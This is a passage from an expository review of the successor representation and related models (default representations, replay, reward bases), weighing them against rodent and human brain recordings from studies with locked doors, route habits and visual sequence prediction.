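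Stachenfeld and colleagues extended the idea to grid cells, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points across a room. They suggested that grid cells hold a compressed form of the successor matrix, made from its eigenvectors, which are patterns over locations that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. If the one-step transition matrix multiplies a pattern by $\mu$, the successor matrix multiplies it by $1/(1-\gamma\mu)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this multiplier is 5.3 for a broad pattern with $\mu=0.9$ and 1.1 for a fine one with $\mu=0.1$. Keeping only the broad patterns gives a smoothed map that takes less storage.

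In simple rooms these patterns resemble grids, and in a square room they line up with the walls, as recorded grids do. But in a rectangular room their spacing can differ along the two walls, while the spacing of real grid cells is about the same in every direction.

### Walls, habits and hidden locks

A new wall changes what an animal sees and how it moves, as well as where it can go. In the boundary vector cell model, place cells receive input from neurons that respond to a wall at a certain distance and direction. A barrier would then alter place fields even if the cells did not predict where the animal will go. De Cothi and Barry (2020) combined the two explanations in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, building successor features from boundary-sensitive cells and reproducing the effects of inserted barriers.

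In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) changed which routes were possible without moving the walls. Five rats searched for food in four identical boxes joined by doors that they could push open. The researchers could lock each door in one or both directions, and a locked door looked and felt like an unlocked one until a rat pushed it. The rats soon learned which doors were locked and pushed them less.

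Locking the doors did not noticeably change how the rats' place cells fired in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Firing patterns before and after the locking were as similar as patterns from two sessions with all doors open. Of 56 cells with a firing field near a door that was locked in both directions, only three changed in a way that matched the new connections, no more than expected from ordinary drift. Duvelle and colleagues conclude that these cells don't explicitly encode connectivity, though they suggest that predictive effects might appear when animals repeat the same routes. In the periods they analysed, the rats were foraging all over the boxes.

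More recent evidence points to the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) trained successor features on paths that rodents actually took, which tend to run along walls and pause in corners. They compared these with features trained on random paths and with simulated place cells that made no predictions. The table shows how closely each model's pattern of similarities between parts of the room matched the pattern in the recordings, where 1 is a perfect match.

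| Recorded region | Successor features, real paths | Successor features, random paths | Place cells without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subiculum | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CA1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The animals' real paths gave a significantly better fit than either alternative in the subiculum but not in CA1, so neither prediction nor the animals' habits clearly improved the description of CA1 cells. The best-fitting predictions reached about 20 seconds ahead in the subiculum and one second in CA1. If predictions in CA1 reach only that far, any effect of a locked door on CA1 activity would be confined to the area right beside the door.

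Each model used the longest path that any animal in a dataset had taken, so the comparison mostly reflects habits that rodents share. Bennett and colleagues also ran a test that used each animal's own movements. When an animal changed its preferred direction along a wall between two trials, subicular fields shifted the opposite way, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only −0.22. The correlation in CA1 was −0.11 and not statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two regions differ.

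| What changes | Expected if cells encode only places and walls | Expected if cells encode successors | Recordings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible wall appears | Nearby fields change | Nearby fields change | Nearby place fields change |
| A door locks without a visible sign | No change | Fields near the door change | No change in CA1 |
| The animal adopts a new route in the same layout | No change | Fields shift with the habit | CA1 fields skew on tracks; subicular fields shift slightly; grid cells stay the same |

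The grid cell result comes from an experiment by Derdikman and colleagues. The walls of a hairpin maze altered the grid patterns, but training rats to run the same route in an open room did not. A successor representation of the rats' own behaviour should have changed in both cases.

### Flashing one dot out of four

*Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* (Ekman, Kusch and de Lange, 2023) tested the idea in 35 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants saw four dots flash in a fixed order (A, B, C, D) within half a second. After hundreds of repetitions, the researchers sometimes showed only one dot. If B appeared alone, a successor representation should activate the locations of C and D but not A, whereas a memory that only links items seen together should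 activate all three.

Each patch of tissue in the primary visual cortex responds to one part of the visual field. Patches that respond to the locations of later dots were more active than those for earlier dots, by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of this difference across participants. The hippocampus was also more active for the later locations, by about 0.46 standard deviations. The estimated discount factor in the visual cortex was 0.14, so the predictions faded almost completely after one step.

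The successor model fitted activity in the visual cortex better than the simple association model, but only modestly ($p=0.028$). Activity at the locations of earlier dots also fell below baseline, which neither model predicts. When the researchers later flashed single dots to map each location, the hippocampal pattern reflected how close locations were in the sequence, both earlier and later, and a successor model fitted it less well.

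*The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation* also reports signals for both earlier and later steps in higher visual areas. The study, which used detailed virtual reality scenes, detected no such predictions in early visual cortex. A successor representation of a one-way sequence would contain only the later steps. Mehrotra and Dubé (2023), in *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, review a navigation experiment in which prefrontal activity reflected a longer stretch of the future than hippocampal activity did.

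Ekman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish stored long-run predictions from ones the brain computes step by step, since both activate C and D after B. They suggest changing the sequence and measuring how quickly brain activity adapts. The car, tree and boat task from the revaluation experiments would suit this. After participants learn that the tree now leads to the kite, researchers could show them the car for the first time since the change. Activity for the boat would indicate an outdated stored prediction, while activity for the kite would indicate that the brain had either updated the prediction or planned step by step. Showing the car when participants have no choice to make would make such planning less likely. Researchers could then check whether participants with boat activity also made the wrong choices.

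### Repair by replay

During rest, hippocampal cells often fire in the same order as they did along a route the animal has taken, but much faster. This *replay* could update stored predictions without further walking, much as rehearsal does in Russek and colleagues' simulations.

Suppose again that the corridor used to lead from X through Y to Z, and the animal discovers, starting from Y, that Y now leads to W. It corrects its prediction for Y, but its prediction for X still includes Z. If it then replays the step from X to Y, it can update its prediction for X to include W with a weight of 0.81. Replaying that step before learning about W would change nothing, and replaying the whole old route from X to Z would restore the outdated prediction. Replay therefore helps only if the brain combines old steps with the new one in a suitable order.

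*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how neurons might learn successor representations. In its simulated network, a connection strengthens when one cell fires shortly before another. This rule amounts to bootstrapping at walking speed but works like eligibility traces at the speed of replay. The network can also learn from replayed shortcuts that the animal never took. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related mechanism that uses time-compressed firing sequences during movement.

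These models show that replay could repair a prediction. To confirm that it does, researchers would have to show that replay of the relevant steps after a route change predicts, or ideally causes, a correct first choice.

### Predictions that don't depend on current habits

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) proposes that the brain stores predictions under a *default policy*, such as choosing each exit with equal probability, and uses them to compute a better policy for the current goal.

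The difficulty in ordinary planning is that the best choice now depends on the best choice at every later step. Piray and Daw simplify this by letting the agent choose a probability for each next state and charging it a control cost for departing from the default policy $\pi^d$. The cost is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The best achievable trade-off between value and cost then has a simple formula:

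$$\max_\pi\Big(\sum_{s'}\pi(s')\,v(s')-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^d)\Big)=\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\pi^d(s')\,e^{v(s')/\lambda}$$

This soft maximum lies between the default policy's average and the true maximum. If one works with $z(s)=e^{v(s)/\lambda}$ instead of the values themselves, the Bellman equation becomes linear, and its solution is

$$z=M\,P\,e^{r/\lambda},\qquad M=\big(\mathrm{diag}(e^{-r_N/\lambda})-T_N\big)^{-1}$$

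Here $r$ contains the rewards of the goals, $r_N$ the rewards of all other states (usually a small negative reward per step), $T_N$ the default transition probabilities between those other states, and $P$ the default probabilities of stepping from them to each goal. The matrix $M$, called the default representation, stays the same when the goals' rewards change. The agent moves to each next state with probability proportional to $\pi^d(s')\,z(s')$.

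In the earlier two-corridor example, random-policy successor predictions undervalued the left corridor because they averaged its room worth 5 with the empty room beside it. With $\lambda=1$ and no step penalties, the soft maximum corrects this by giving 4.3 for the left and 3 for the right, so the agent prefers the left. If control is penalized heavily, with $\lambda=10$, the left falls to 2.8 and the agent wrongly prefers the right again.

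#### Correcting the map for a barrier

Changing the rewards leaves $M$ unchanged, but locking a door changes it. Suppose a start room S has two exits. The short route to the goal passes through rooms A1 and A2, and the long route through B1, B2 and B3. Let $\lambda=1$, with a reward of −2.3 for passing through each room and 6.9 for reaching the goal. Since $e^{2.3}$ is about 10 and $e^{6.9}$ about 1,000, each room on the way divides $z$ by ten. This gives 100 for A2, 10 for A1 and 1 for B1. In S, $z$ is the average of 10 and 1, divided by ten, or 0.55. The agent takes the short route with probability 10/11, or 91 per cent.

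Somebody then locks the door between A1 and A2, so that A1 leads only back to S. Only one row of the matrix inside the inverse changes, the row for A1. Piray and Daw use the Woodbury identity, a standard result about matrix inverses, to calculate the new solution from the old one:

$$z'=z-m\,\frac{d\,z}{1+d\,m}$$

The row $d$ lists the changes for A1, which are +1 for the lost connection to A2 and −1 for the new connection to S. The column $m$ comes from the old map and measures how strongly each room leads to A1. Its entries are 0.1 for A1, 0.005 for S and 0 for the other rooms.

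The agent first calculates how much A1 has lost, $d\,z=100-0.55=99.45$. It divides this by $1+d\,m=0.995$ to account for the possibility of returning to A1, which gives 99.95. It then multiplies 99.95 by each room's entry in $m$ and subtracts the result.

| Room | Old $z$ | Correction | New $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| A1 | 10 | 9.995 | 0.005 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent in S now takes the short route only 0.5 per cent of the time, although it has not walked from S since the door was locked. The earlier formula for the change in the successor matrix had the new matrix on its right-hand side, but this one uses only the old map and the changed row. Piray and Daw point out that a similar calculation can update a successor representation, but the updated representation's predictions would still be based on the old policy.

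The agent has to know which connection changed and what replaced it. The method also assumes that the agent can choose its next state, as in a maze. When chance determines the next state, the method overestimates value. In the opening example, if the agent treats the 0.7 and 0.3 chances of outcomes A and C as default probabilities at a junction, the soft maximum at $\lambda=1$ is 0.64, although the true average is −0.8. The agent therefore prefers action 1 to the safe option worth 0.5, even though its predictions and its weight on C are correct. Piray and Daw describe a similar failure and predict that people will either make such errors or avoid them through slower planning, but they knew of no test of this prediction.

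The theory fits the finding that grid patterns changed with walls but not with trained routes, because a default policy needn't follow habits. Its correction terms for walls also resemble the activity of border cells, which fire near the edges of a room. Piray and Daw fitted their theory to existing results, so it still needs new recordings designed to test it. For example, it predicts that hills or rough ground should stretch distances in the grid map.

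### Looking a few steps ahead

Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that a brain could also plan further ahead by using an up-to-date model for the first few steps and stored predictions for the rest. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) simulates a network that decides when to pause and imagine sequences of actions, and links these sequences to hippocampal replay.

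How far ahead such an agent must look depends on where its stored predictions are wrong. In the row of seven rooms with a locked door between rooms 1 and 2, an agent in room 2 still assigns that room a stored value of 1. If it imagines pushing the door $n$ times, this false value shrinks to $0.9^n$. Walking to the other end is worth 0.66, so the agent must look five steps ahead to reliably turn round. The other end is also five steps away, so the stored predictions save no planning here.

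### Separate values for food, water and salt

Bodily needs change what outcomes are worth, sometimes in ways an animal has never experienced. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar water and another extremely salty water, which they disliked. When researchers then put the rats for the first time in a state that mimicked salt deprivation, the rats immediately approached the salt lever.

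Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this by assuming that the brain learns a separate value $V_i$ for each type of reward and adds them up according to current needs:

$$V(s)=\sum_i m_i\,V_i(s)$$

If the weight $m_i$ for salt changes from −1 to 2, the value of the salt lever changes at once. The calculation is the same as for successor features, with amounts of food, water or salt as the features. For 100 states and three types of reward, the brain would store 300 values, compared with 10,000 entries in a successor matrix.

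Reward bases give up some flexibility for this saving. If the water moves, a successor learner can multiply its old predictions by the new reward locations, but an agent with reward bases has to relearn the values for water. A locked door makes both kinds of stored prediction wrong. Reward bases also can't revalue a single food that has become harmless or poisonous if all foods share one value. But the weights on the bases come from the body's current state, so the animal doesn't have to infer them from past rewards, whereas many artificial agents do.

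Millidge and colleagues' theory implies that individual dopamine neurons, which are thought to signal errors in predicted reward, should respond more to some types of reward than to others. The researchers reanalysed recordings of 19 such neurons from one monkey that received juice or banana. The neurons responded to the overall value of the reward, but some also responded more to signs of juice and others to signs of banana. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it doesn't show that the monkey combined separate values when its needs changed.

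### From a code to a choice

A brain region can carry a predictive code that doesn't influence behaviour. In Ekman and colleagues' experiment, people with stronger predictions in the visual cortex were no better at the task, and participants had nothing to decide when a single dot appeared. Duvelle and colleagues found the reverse. Their rats avoided locked doors even though the activity of the recorded place cells stayed the same, so something else in the brain must have stored the change to the doors.

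Even if the code affects choices, its effect depends on how other regions use it. Tsurumi and Morita (2025) note in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* that earlier network models of the hippocampus explained how it could compute a successor representation but not how the brain would use one to select actions. In their simulated maze, feeding the representation to the part that selects actions sped up learning, while feeding it to the part that estimates values made little difference. Recordings from the hippocampus alone would look the same in both cases. To establish that choices depend on the code, researchers would have to alter it and check whether the animal's choices change as predicted.

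Choices based on predictions can still be bad. Rats that have learned to associate a signal with a particular food press the lever for that food more when the signal appears, even when they are full. Piray and Daw propose that the signal shifts the rats' default policy towards that food. On this account, the rats' prediction is accurate but leads them to work for food they no longer need.
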